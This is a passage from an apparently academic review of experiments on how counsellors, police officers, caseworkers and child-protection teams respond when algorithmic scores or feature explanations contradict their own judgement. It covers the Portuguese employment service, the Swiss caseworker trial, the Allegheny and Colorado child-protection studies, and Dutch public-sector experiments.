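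To test the idea, the researchers took the seven features that best accounted for counsellors' final ratings, including age, income support and past long-term unemployment. They then counted how many of the seven were among the six features on each client's list. If the centre hadn't shown a list, they counted how many would have been on it.

The analysis is a difference-in-differences, like the later paper's analysis of accuracy. It takes the gap in confidence between the centres for clients with many matches and subtracts the gap for clients with none. The method assumes that the two gaps would have been equal if no centre had shown a list.

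The published regression gives these averages on the scale of 1 to 5:

| Matching features | Control centres | Explanation centres | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

The published effect of 0.284 is the second difference minus the first. Almost all of it comes from the clients with no matches, for whom counsellors' confidence was a quarter of a point lower at the explanation centres. When the list was full of familiar features, confidence was only 0.034 higher there. The effect is better described as counsellors losing confidence when none of the reasons matched theirs than as gaining it when many did. The standard errors suggest that clients with no matches were rare, making up only about one in 25 of those with two or fewer matches.

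The loss of confidence may come from difficulty in interpreting six features that a counsellor seldom thinks about, and have little to do with beliefs.

The counsellor and the model can also disagree about a feature that this analysis counts as a match. Wan and colleagues counted a feature as matching if it mattered to counsellors and appeared on the list, regardless of the direction of its effect. For example, counsellors tended to give lower ratings to clients whose last contract had simply ended. If "contract ended" appeared on a high-risk client's list, it was there because it raised the risk, but the analysis would count this contradiction as a match.

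The same problem affects a further analysis of cases in which counsellors raised the model's rating. When the list included two or more of the features associated with raising it, confidence was 0.18 higher at the explanation centres than at the control centres. When it included none, confidence was 0.09 lower. This is a real gain, and at first sight it is the best evidence for the confirmation account. But counsellors can raise only a "low" or "medium" rating, and a low-risk client's list contains only features that lowered the score. Each match on such a list was with a feature that the model had treated as a good sign, in a client whose rating the counsellor had just raised. By the reasoning of the later paper, those lists contradicted the counsellors' beliefs, yet they may have contributed to the gain in confidence. (Medium-risk lists contain features of both kinds, and the paper doesn't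 report the two categories separately.)

The two papers classified college in opposite ways. It was one of the features associated with lowering a rating, so the earlier paper counted its appearance on a list as a match, which should have made counsellors more confident about lowering the rating. The later paper counted the same line as a conflict when it appeared on a high-risk client's list.

The 2022 analysis therefore suggests that familiar features affect confidence, but it can't show what a contradiction does. If the confirmation account extends to contradictions, they should make officials less confident. The account doesn't directly predict how often officials override or how well they choose. In the later analysis, counsellors were more confident when they saw college on the list and kept the rating, which is the opposite of what the account would suggest. The other five features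 on those lists may have matched the counsellors' beliefs, but neither paper reports how often they did.

### Uneven learning

People may also adjust their beliefs in response to explanations, more readily when the explanations fit what they already believe. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. An investor has ten units of money and can keep them or lend them to a borrower. If the investor lends them, the borrower has 30 units and can keep them all or repay, which leaves the investor with 20. Before deciding, the investor sees ten of the borrower's traits, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. The borrowers were 50 people from an earlier study who had already chosen whether they would repay (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, online appendix).

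Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers on their own. They then made 20 more decisions with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Of the participants, 301 also saw coloured bars, produced with LIME, that showed how each trait had affected the prediction, while the other 306 saw only the prediction. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without help. Participants didn't learn how any of their decisions had turned out until the end.

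Bauer and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much weight participants gave each trait. The bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against a borrower and patience in their favour, which participants already tended to believe. Participants who saw the bars gave both traits much more weight, even after the bars were gone. At that point, they weighted competitiveness about two and a half times as heavily as they had at the start.

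Participants had relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the prediction. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars and returned to roughly the original weighting afterwards. So the bars had a lasting effect only where they confirmed participants' beliefs. For agreeableness, the bars differed from those beliefs only in how much the trait matters, not in the direction of its effect, so this was not a contradicting explanation in the sense used here.

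The explanations also led to worse decisions. Once the model's predictions were available, participants who saw the bars made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only the prediction. The two groups had performed equally well before that. Most of the gap came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants who saw the bars refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. Yet very competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as everyone else. Decisions got worse here because the explanation confirmed a mistaken belief, whereas in the Portuguese experiment accuracy fell most when the list contained an apparent contradiction.

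Roughly four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the participants in either group, and more often than the model, which was about 70% accurate. This is a weakness of the game, and one that Guo and colleagues warned about in other experiments. The bars might have done less harm if participants had known the overall repayment rate.

The second experiment comes much closer to a counsellor's situation. In it, 153 people from the German property industry, averaging almost 14 years' experience, estimated asking prices for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before seeing any predictions, the experts used sliders to state how many euros per square metre they thought each of these added or took away, and rated their confidence.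 They then priced eight flats with no help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values. Afterwards they set the sliders again.

Experts who saw SHAP values changed their slider settings by an average of €299, compared with about €166 for the others, whether or not they had seen predictions. The experts therefore learned nothing measurable about the individual features from predictions alone.

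Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, and as conflicting if the signs differed. This is the distinction that matters for a contradicting explanation, and here the researchers had asked each person what they believed. About half of the explanations conflicted with the expert's belief. The table shows how much higher an expert's final estimate was, on average, for each extra €100 that SHAP credited to a feature:

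| The expert's confidence in the original belief | SHAP value had the same sign | SHAP value had the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | €47 | €30 |
| Low | €45 | €34 |
| High | €45 | €15 |

Experts who felt unsure learned almost as much from a contradiction as from a confirmation, and the small difference could be due to chance. Those who felt sure learned about a third as much. Even they moved somewhat towards the model, so "discounting" describes their reaction better than "rejecting". *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) found a similar discount when people read the results of data analyses.

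Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, they argue, a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. That is true if the person knows how reliable the model is. Someone who doesn't know has good reason to trust a surprising figure less than an expected one, and a figure with the opposite sign to the one they expected will usually be more surprising. The experiment therefore shows that people learn unevenly, but it doesn't prove that they are irrational to do so.

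The experts also used what they had learned where it didn't apply. Their last task was to price a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different housing market, which the model's training data did not cover. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne gave an average price of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. For districts with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600. The experts who had seen SHAP values were not significantly less accurate overall, but a counsellor could make the same kind of mistake by learning from lists about older graduates that a degree raises risk, and then applying this to a 25-year-old.

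On this account, a contradicting explanation should make officials override slightly less often, because it moves their beliefs partway towards the model's. Officials with the firmest beliefs should change least. The account gives no particular reason to expect officials to become much worse at choosing cases. It could still explain the Portuguese result if other lines on the same lists made the counsellors' choices worse. Many of the graduates were presumably older, and a counsellor who saw "over 56" confirmed as a risk may have given age too much weight, much as the investors did with competitiveness.

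### Error detection

A contradiction might also be useful as a warning. If the reasons for a prediction make no sense, perhaps the prediction is wrong.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people begin by assuming an AI system will reach the same answer they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer. The more similar the two explanations are, the more likely they think it is that the system chose that answer.

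The comparison enters through Bayes' rule. The probability that a person assigns to an answer after seeing the explanation is proportional to

(their initial probability for that answer) × e^(−λ(1 − s)),

where s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the explanation they see and the one they would have given for that answer, and λ sets how quickly the effect fades as the two diverge. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a system labelled a picture "toaster" and otherwise expects "quill". The system's explanation highlights part of the picture. This has a similarity of 0.3 to what the person would have marked for a toaster and 0.8 to what they would have marked for a quill. With λ set at 4, their probability for "toaster" drops from 80% to 35%.

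Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures. An image-recognition system had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly, and participants chose which of two labels they thought it had given. Forty-one participants saw only the picture, and 46 also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the system. Separate groups drew the areas they considered important for each label, so the researchers could directly measure the explanations people would have given.

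Without maps, participants guessed 73% of the time that the system had labeled a picture correctly, although it had mislabeled most of the pictures. The maps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the system was wrong and about three points less accurate when it was right. The theory's predictions for individual pictures correlated strongly with participants' choices (0.86, where 1 is perfect). But for 33 of the 89 pictures, participants guessed less accurately with the map than without it. Some maps were poor, and a system can rely on strange parts of a picture and still label it correctly.

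Participants were guessing the system's answer, whereas a counsellor already knows it and must decide whether to accept it. Most people are also very good at recognising toasters, so the areas they would mark are a good standard for judging the system. Counsellors' beliefs about unemployment are much less reliable, and a model can be right for reasons they would never have thought of.

When Chen and colleagues observed people deciding whether to accept a model's prediction, participants overrode it mainly because they had a strong feeling about the answer, disagreed with something in the explanation, or noticed a sign that the model was unreliable. Disagreeing with the explanation rarely exposed an error. When the explanation listed features, there were 47 cases in which both the model and the participant's own first answer were wrong. Participants found the right answer in only three of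 these, each time because they objected to the weight of a feature. When the explanation showed two similar examples instead, they found the right answer in ten of 40 such cases, mostly after seeing that the model had got at least one of the examples wrong.

Participants working alone were right about 60% of the time. Lists of features improved accuracy little or not at all (61% for incomes and 64% for professions), while examples raised it to 71% in both tasks. These percentages are rough because there were only 26 participants. The model was right in 62.5% of the cases because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes.

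Some people override a model without deciding that it is unreliable. In the investment game, participants who saw the bars gave the prediction 27% less weight than those who didn't, but the two groups' estimates of the model's accuracy were almost the same (72% and 71%). Those who saw the bars seem to have relied more on individual bars and less on the prediction, which fits the attention account better than the error-detection account.

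A contradiction can reasonably lower someone's trust in both the model and their own belief. Suppose a counsellor is 90% sure that a degree lowers a client's risk and 70% sure that the model is sound. Suppose also that a sound model always shows the true direction of the effect, while an unsound one is equally likely to show either direction. After seeing that the degree raised the score, the counsellor's confidence should fall from 70% to 32% for the model and from 90% to 61% for the belief about the degree. Having less trust in the model is a reason to override more ratings, but being less sure of the belief is a reason to override fewer. A counsellor who started with a weaker belief or more trust in the model would lean towards overriding fewer.

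If officials mainly use explanations to detect errors, a contradicting explanation should lead them to override the score more often and feel more confident when they do. They will make good decisions if explanations tend to contradict their beliefs when the model is wrong, but bad ones if the model is usually right for reasons they find strange.

### How the accounts fit the employment-service results

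The later paper by Wan and colleagues doesn't report how often counsellors overrode ratings, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Average accuracy in college cases depends on how accurate the retained and the overridden ratings were, and on how many there were of each. Accuracy was 13.9 points lower at the explanation centres overall, and 7.3 points lower for retained ratings. Overridden ratings were 27.5 points less accurate than retained ones at the explanation centres, and 15.6 points less accurate at the control centres. If counsellors at the control centres overrode about half of the college cases, as the standard errors suggest, then the share p at the explanation centres follows from

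13.9 = 7.3 + 27.5p − 15.6 × 0.5,

which gives p ≈ 0.52. Starting from 40% or 60% instead of half would give 47% or 58%. The calculation assumes that graduates had similar risk scores in both sets of centres. For clients without college on the list, the same method suggests a rise from about 27% to 33%.

So counsellors who saw the list probably overrode about as many graduates' ratings as those who didn't, but chose much worse. The table compares this with what each account would lead one to expect from a contradicting explanation:

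| | How often officials override | How well they choose cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Could go either way | Worse | Lower when overriding |
| Confirmation | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lower |
| Uneven learning | Slightly less often | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Error detection | More often | Depends on whether contradictions accompany errors | Higher when overriding |
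| **Employment service** | **About the same (rough estimate)** | **Much worse** | **Higher when retaining, perhaps slightly lower when overriding** |

The attention explanation fits the results best, although partly because it predicts less than the error detection explanation, so fewer results could contradict it. It is also the explanation Wan and colleagues proposed for these same results. Error detection fits worst, since counsellors don't seem to have overridden more graduates' ratings or felt surer when they overrode one.

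However, a steady override rate could conceal two opposite reactions. Some counsellors may have lost faith in the model and started overriding scores for graduates that they would previously have accepted, while others lost faith in their own judgement and stopped making good overrides. Accuracy would fall in both groups, but the total number of overrides would hardly change. To test this, researchers would need each counsellor's beliefs about degrees and their override rates before and after the lists appeared.

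Override rates alone don't show whether people override at the right times. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published since 2023, that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They found no consensus on how to measure this. Attempts to improve people's reliance on the advice, such as adding explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the review offers little guidance about experienced officials.

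The timing of the effect would help show whether the line about college merely distracts counsellors or whether they learn from it. If it distracts them, the harm should disappear as soon as the line is off the screen. If they learn from it, the effect should grow over the months and spread to graduates whose lists don't mention college. The Portuguese data cover nine months and include every client's list, so the team could check this without a new experiment.

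Testing for error detection would require a new question. Counsellors could estimate the chance that the model is right about a client before and after they see the list. If a contradiction lowers a counsellor's estimate and the counsellor then overrides the model, they are treating the contradiction as a sign of error. If the estimate stays the same but their choices still get worse, a record of what they asked the client would show whether they stopped looking for other information.

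## Evidence from other public agencies

Researchers have studied how police officers, civil servants, caseworkers and child-protection staff respond when an algorithm's advice differs from their own judgment. Most of this work concerns disagreement with the score, or with a recommendation that serves the same purpose. Only one of the experiments, with Dutch police officers, gave participants a reason for the advice, and none of the studies recorded whether a reason contradicted what an official believed. The studies do show when people resist an algorithm's advice, and those in child protection give some idea of whether resisting it was wise.

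### Dutch police officers and unwelcome advice

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) varied whether advice agreed with police officers' judgment and whether it came with a reason. In May 2021 they sent an online survey to about 400 officers through four local police departments, and 124 completed at least part of the experiment. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each, chose one of two locations from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total.

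The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which location would seem natural. In the cash-machine scenario, the robbers had driven off in a fast car, and officers expected such robbers to head for the highway, which was near location A but not location B. The researchers randomized which location the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason for A was that robbers often flee by highway, and the reason for B was that a patrol there would stop the suspects from reaching the next town.

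Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Overall, officers trusted advice that fitted their profession's usual judgment 0.38 points more than advice that didn't (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Giving a reason raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so it may have had no effect.

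The effect of disagreement may be larger than this for an individual officer. When asked how well the advice matched their own professional judgment, officers rated the locations chosen to fit it only about 0.64 standard deviations higher than the others. Some officers evidently differed from their colleagues about which location was the obvious one.

If reasons make unwelcome advice harder to accept, the gap in trust between welcome and unwelcome advice should be wider when the system gives reasons. The average gap was narrower, at 0.27 points with reasons and 0.53 without. But the confidence interval for this change runs from a narrowing of 0.89 points to a widening of 0.37, so the experiment was too small to tell whether reasons make officers more or less receptive to advice they doubt. Part of the 0.53-point gap may also be due to chance, because among officers who received no reasons,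 those given welcome advice reported more trust in technology generally than those given unwelcome advice (5.60 against 5.03). Selten and colleagues considered this difference too small to matter much and thought the advice itself might have caused it.

Their paper concludes that officers trust and follow advice that matches their judgment, but its evidence about following is weaker than its evidence about trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but the paper doesn't compare how often they followed advice that matched their judgment and advice that contradicted it. According to its published equation, an officer with a trust rating of 4 would follow the recommendation about 52% of the time, and one with a rating of 6 about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.38 points in trust would therefore change the rate by only about two percentage points. Disagreement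 could also affect officers' choices in ways other than by changing their trust. And an officer who has already decided to go to location A may rate advice to go there as more trustworthy for that reason.

A fifth group of officers chose between the locations without any advice, but the researchers left this group out of their analysis because none of their hypotheses concerned it. Comparing the other groups with this one would have shown how much the advice changed officers' choices.

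The experiment also can't show whether officers were right to resist, because the crimes were invented and neither location was the correct answer.

The reasons also differed from those on a list of SHAP features. An officer can accept that location B blocks the road to the next town and still prefer the highway, because that reason doesn't contradict the belief that robbers use highways. No officer saw an explanation that did, such as "robbers in fast cars usually avoid the highway".

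### Advice that fits a stereotype

Some of the beliefs officials hold when they read a score are prejudices about groups of people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits such a prejudice.

In their first study, 605 Dutch citizens acted as school board members, a role that volunteers sometimes fill in the Netherlands, and decided which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human consultants, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to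 choose which source to believe.

Most participants believed the written evaluation. Only 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when an algorithm had produced the score, and 11.9% did so when consultants had. The result gives no evidence that people defer to algorithms more than to human experts, at least when a colleague's written opinion contradicts the score.

The second study added an ethnic stereotype by varying the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered 792 participants of Dutch descent. They followed the score 8.6% of the time when the teacher had the Dutch surname and 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan one. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, with a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test and 0.083 in a two-sided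 test. The researchers justified the one-sided test by predicting the direction in advance.

A third study repeated the experiment with civil servants, 1,203 of them of Dutch descent, and found the opposite. The table shows how often participants in the last two studies dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher:

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
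| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, nearly all of the difference came from those who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the surname changed the rate by one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the effect as common to both sources because the gap between them could be due to chance (p = 0.147). But the study gives little direct evidence that stereotypes affect how people use an algorithm's score.

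The civil servants answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that considered nationality when selecting families for fraud checks, and had wrongly accused many of them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants alert to discrimination. They add that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced because the survey panel had links to the government.

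One result supports the idea that the scandal had some effect. Civil servants followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (6.9% against 8.8%). But distrust of algorithms doesn't explain why civil servants also spared the teacher with a Moroccan surname when the low score came from consultants.

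The second study is also hard to treat as evidence about advice because every participant saw a score. It can't distinguish people who believed the low score because it matched a stereotype from people who would have dismissed Ms El Amrani anyway. A group that saw only the written evaluations would have settled this.

Neither study recorded participants' views of Moroccan-Dutch teachers, and the scores came without explanations. The studies therefore can't show how people would react to an explanation that, for example, listed a foreign nationality as lowering someone's risk.

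### Caseworkers who stated their expectations first

In the field experiment in Fribourg, Switzerland, caseworkers gave their own forecast of each job seeker's unemployment before they saw the algorithm's. This let Arni and Körtner identify every case in which the two forecasts disagreed and compare it with similar cases in which the caseworker never saw the algorithm's forecast.

Caseworkers saw the prediction on a coloured "barometer" that placed the job seeker in a risk category without giving reasons. But they knew some of the inputs, because after the first meeting they had entered data that included their assessments of the person's motivation, self-confidence and applications. Statistical models combined this data with administrative records, using about 250 variables in total.

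The predictions were very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own expectations explained 3.3%. On average, a prediction that was 100 days longer corresponded to only about four more days of unemployment, compared with 33 more days for a caseworker's expectation that was 100 days longer.

Arni and Körtner nevertheless found that about 60% of the predictions pointed caseworkers in the right direction, which they took as a sign that the algorithm added information. For example, a prediction counted as helpful if the caseworker expected a job search to take 90 days, the algorithm predicted 150 and the search took 200.

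A prediction with no information can do just as well. Suppose the belief, the prediction and the actual duration are three unrelated numbers drawn at random from the same range. The belief is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest. Two thirds of the time it is the lowest or the highest, so the other two numbers lie on the same side of it and the prediction correctly indicates whether the belief is too low or too high. The predictions in Fribourg could therefore have been close to useless despite the 60% figure, although the three quantities there didn't follow identical distributions.

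Caseworkers could not know how weak the predictions were, and they changed their expectations only slightly. In the 1,174 cases where they gave a second estimate about three months later, caseworkers who had seen the prediction had lowered their estimates by about eight days more than those who hadn't (standard error 4.7). By then, both groups had learned a lot from the job search.

Their behaviour changed more. The main effect was on whether a job seeker had a second meeting within 30 days, which happened in roughly a fifth of cases. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of seeing the prediction, in percentage points, for each combination of prediction and prior expectation:

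| Caseworker's expectation | Prediction up to 90 days | Prediction 91–180 days | Prediction over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| Over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

Early meetings increased most when the caseworker expected a short job search and the algorithm also predicted one, although official guidelines recommended more frequent meetings for people who faced obstacles to finding work.

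Caseworkers' views and the algorithm's predictions differed most in two of the nine cells. Early meetings rose by 5.9 points when the algorithm's prediction was optimistic and the caseworker was pessimistic, and fell by 3.6 points in the opposite case. Caseworkers don't seem to have simply dismissed predictions that contradicted their own views. But the paper gives no standard errors for these sums, and the estimates are imprecise because the 3,183 people are divided among nine cells, each with a treated and an untreated group.

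### An explanation based on blame

Arni and Körtner attribute the pattern to caseworkers' wish to avoid blame. Supervisors in Swiss employment offices track performance figures, half of which depend on how quickly people leave benefits, and discuss the results with their staff. When someone stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor normally can't tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was difficult. A prediction gives the supervisor something to compare the outcome with. If the algorithm forecast 60 days and the person is still looking after 200, the caseworker will find it harder to argue that the case was difficult.

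In the simplest version of their model, the supervisor expects the search to end within κ × p days, where p is the prediction and κ is a fixed number. The caseworker expects it to take b̃ days without extra effort, a figure that combines their original belief with the prediction. Effort e, between 0 and 1, shortens the expected search by that proportion. To meet the supervisor's standard, the caseworker needs

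e = 1 − κp / b̃.

If κ is 0.9 and the prediction and the caseworker's expectation are both 60 days, the supervisor expects 54 days, so the caseworker needs to shorten the search by 10%. A caseworker who expects 120 days would need to shorten it by 55% to meet the same standard, which may seem hopeless. This is the model's explanation for why caseworkers tried hardest when their own expectation was also favourable.

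The model fits poorly when the prediction and the caseworker's expectation are both for a long search. If both are 200 days, the standard is 180 days and the required reduction is again 10%, yet early meetings hardly changed in such cases. The model also does not explain why early meetings fell by seven points when both forecasts were between 91 and 180 days, a drop more than three times its standard error. Finally, the model depends on supervisors seeing the predictions, which the paper assumes.

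Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not give more early meetings to people they expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against another common explanation, which Arni and Körtner contrast with blame: that caseworkers favour easy clients because those clients improve the office's results. If that were the reason, caseworkers should have favoured these clients whether or not they saw a prediction.

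Another possibility is that agreement made caseworkers surer of their judgment. A caseworker who feels certain that someone is close to finding a job might think another meeting worthwhile. This resembles the confirmation account of explanations, but it also doesn't explain why agreement on a long search had no effect. The service didn't ask caseworkers how confident they were.

The extra meetings may have helped. Among people with predictions of up to 90 days, displaying the prediction raised the share who found work within three months by about 6.6 percentage points. Over twelve months, the estimated increase was largest, at about 14 points, among people with a short prediction whose caseworker had expected a long search. It was about seven points when both forecasts were short. The difference is too imprecise to rely on, but the employment results don't clearly support the idea that a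 favourable prediction works best when the caseworker already agrees.

Because the predictions barely correlated with actual durations, people with short predicted durations weren't much easier to place than anyone else. Caseworkers gave extra attention to people the barometer labelled low-risk, many of whom probably needed it.

The Fribourg results suggest that any experiment on explanations that contradict officials' beliefs should record what supervisors can see. A caseworker may be reluctant to reject a listed reason, even one they disagree with, if someone could later hold the rejection against them.

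### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested whether officials can recognise a wrong score. In August 2016, it gave the staff of its child-protection hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. One model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the call. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

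A software fault sometimes made database queries return zeros for facts such as a family's past contact with the agency, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from the correct data. It leaves out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

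When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because after the visits the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers investigated the highest-risk families about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

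Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. At lower scores, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls that were correctly given the same score.

The workers had plenty of information besides the score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which contained the family's real history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Overrides should improve accuracy when the official has information that the model lacks, and this case is close to that.

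However, workers could have produced these results without noticing any mistakes. A worker who listened to the caller, read the family's file and paid little attention to the score would also have investigated many high-risk families with low displayed scores. Workers did pay some attention to the tool. In a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that after the tool was introduced, the share of calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that qualified for mandatory investigation and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

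The later paper uses a regression on 23,626 calls to compare those with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. At first sight, this is strong evidence that workers corrected the tool's errors.

A mistakenly low score shouldn't have made workers investigate the affected families more often than the others. If workers had fully corrected for the mistake, they would have investigated both groups equally often, and if the low scores had misled them, they would have investigated the affected families less. The affected families were probably riskier in ways that even the correct score missed. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault didn't affect families at random and that the affected families may have differed from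 the others. The results show that low scores didn't stop workers from investigating many families who needed attention, but they can't show how much of the pattern came from recognising errors.

Errors in the mandatory marks affected decisions as one would expect if workers partly followed the tool. When a mark was missing by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower than the rest of the regression would predict. A mark added by mistake roughly doubled the odds, although this estimate is imprecise. The marks also constrained workers as well as informing them, since workers needed a supervisor's permission to ignore one.

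The screen showed no explanation and none of the facts behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing them might have led workers either to discover the fault or to trust the summary and stop checking the original records.

The first of these seems plausible for this kind of mistake. A worker who had just read about five earlier reports would have good reason to doubt a screen that showed "no earlier reports: lowers risk". The line would contradict a fact in the file, which anyone could check within a minute. It wouldn't contradict the worker's beliefs about what raises or lowers risk, because the worker would agree that having no earlier reports is a good sign. A counsellor who sees "college education: raises risk" has no comparable fact to check. Explanations may therefore be better at exposing wrong data than at resolving disagreements about what correct data mean, but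 the Allegheny studies can't be used to test this, because nobody in them saw an explanation.

### A randomised trial with children's health as the outcome

The Allegheny studies assess decisions mainly by the agency's own later actions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) instead measured whether children came to less harm. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect.

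In this county, teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly chose which households would have a score available, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. When a score was available, a team member looked it up after the team had heard the allegation. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

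The chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for the top score of 20. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation at all. The team had both the allegation and the record of past contact, and its members could look up nearly everything the model used. They knew what kinds of facts went into the model, but nobody told them why a particular child's score was high or low.

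Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm and avoidable emergency visits, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046, only just below the usual threshold). They had chosen the six outcomes before the trial, but not the index that combined them. The reduction was slightly larger, at 0.062 standard deviations, among children who entered in the trial's first year and so had more time to show any benefit.

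The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. They didn't do it by obeying the score, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than similar children in the control group. Grimon and Mills also estimated that teams using the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

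The teams' written notes may help explain how a score could help people who didn't follow it. When a score was available, the notes put more emphasis on family structure and on how the family's circumstances had changed in light of its history. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together old records and left them more time to think about the new allegation.

This is nearly the opposite of the attention account of the Portuguese job centres, in which a surprising line on the screen may have distracted counsellors from other things they knew. Both can be true, because a single number can summarise a family's past so that a team can move on to the present, while a list of features draws attention back to particular parts of that past, which people may then argue about. But a list might also help a team see more quickly which part of the history to look into.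 The trial compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether adding reasons would have helped or hurt.

The study also can't show what happened when a score contradicted a team's judgment, because nobody recorded the team's view before the score was read aloud. Group discussion may also affect how people respond to a score they find strange, since a team member can raise the problem and hear what four colleagues think, while a counsellor has to interpret the score alone.

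### The studies compared

"Beliefs measured" in the table means that researchers asked the participants themselves what they thought.

| Study and setting | Beliefs measured? | Explanations shown? | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues: Dutch police officers, invented crimes | Partly: officers rated how well the advice matched their judgment | Yes, in randomly chosen scenarios | Trust, and whether officers followed the advice | Trust was 0.38 points higher (scale of 1 to 7) when the advice fitted usual judgment; no clear effect of explanations |
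| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc: Dutch citizens, invented teachers | No | No | Whether participants followed a low score | 12.3% followed it for a teacher with a Moroccan surname, 8.6% for one with a Dutch surname |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc: Dutch civil servants, same task | No | No | Same | 5.0% and 8.3%, the reverse pattern |
| Arni and Körtner: Swiss caseworkers, real job seekers | Yes: expected length of unemployment, before the prediction | No | Early meetings, finding work | Early meetings rose most when prediction and belief were both short |
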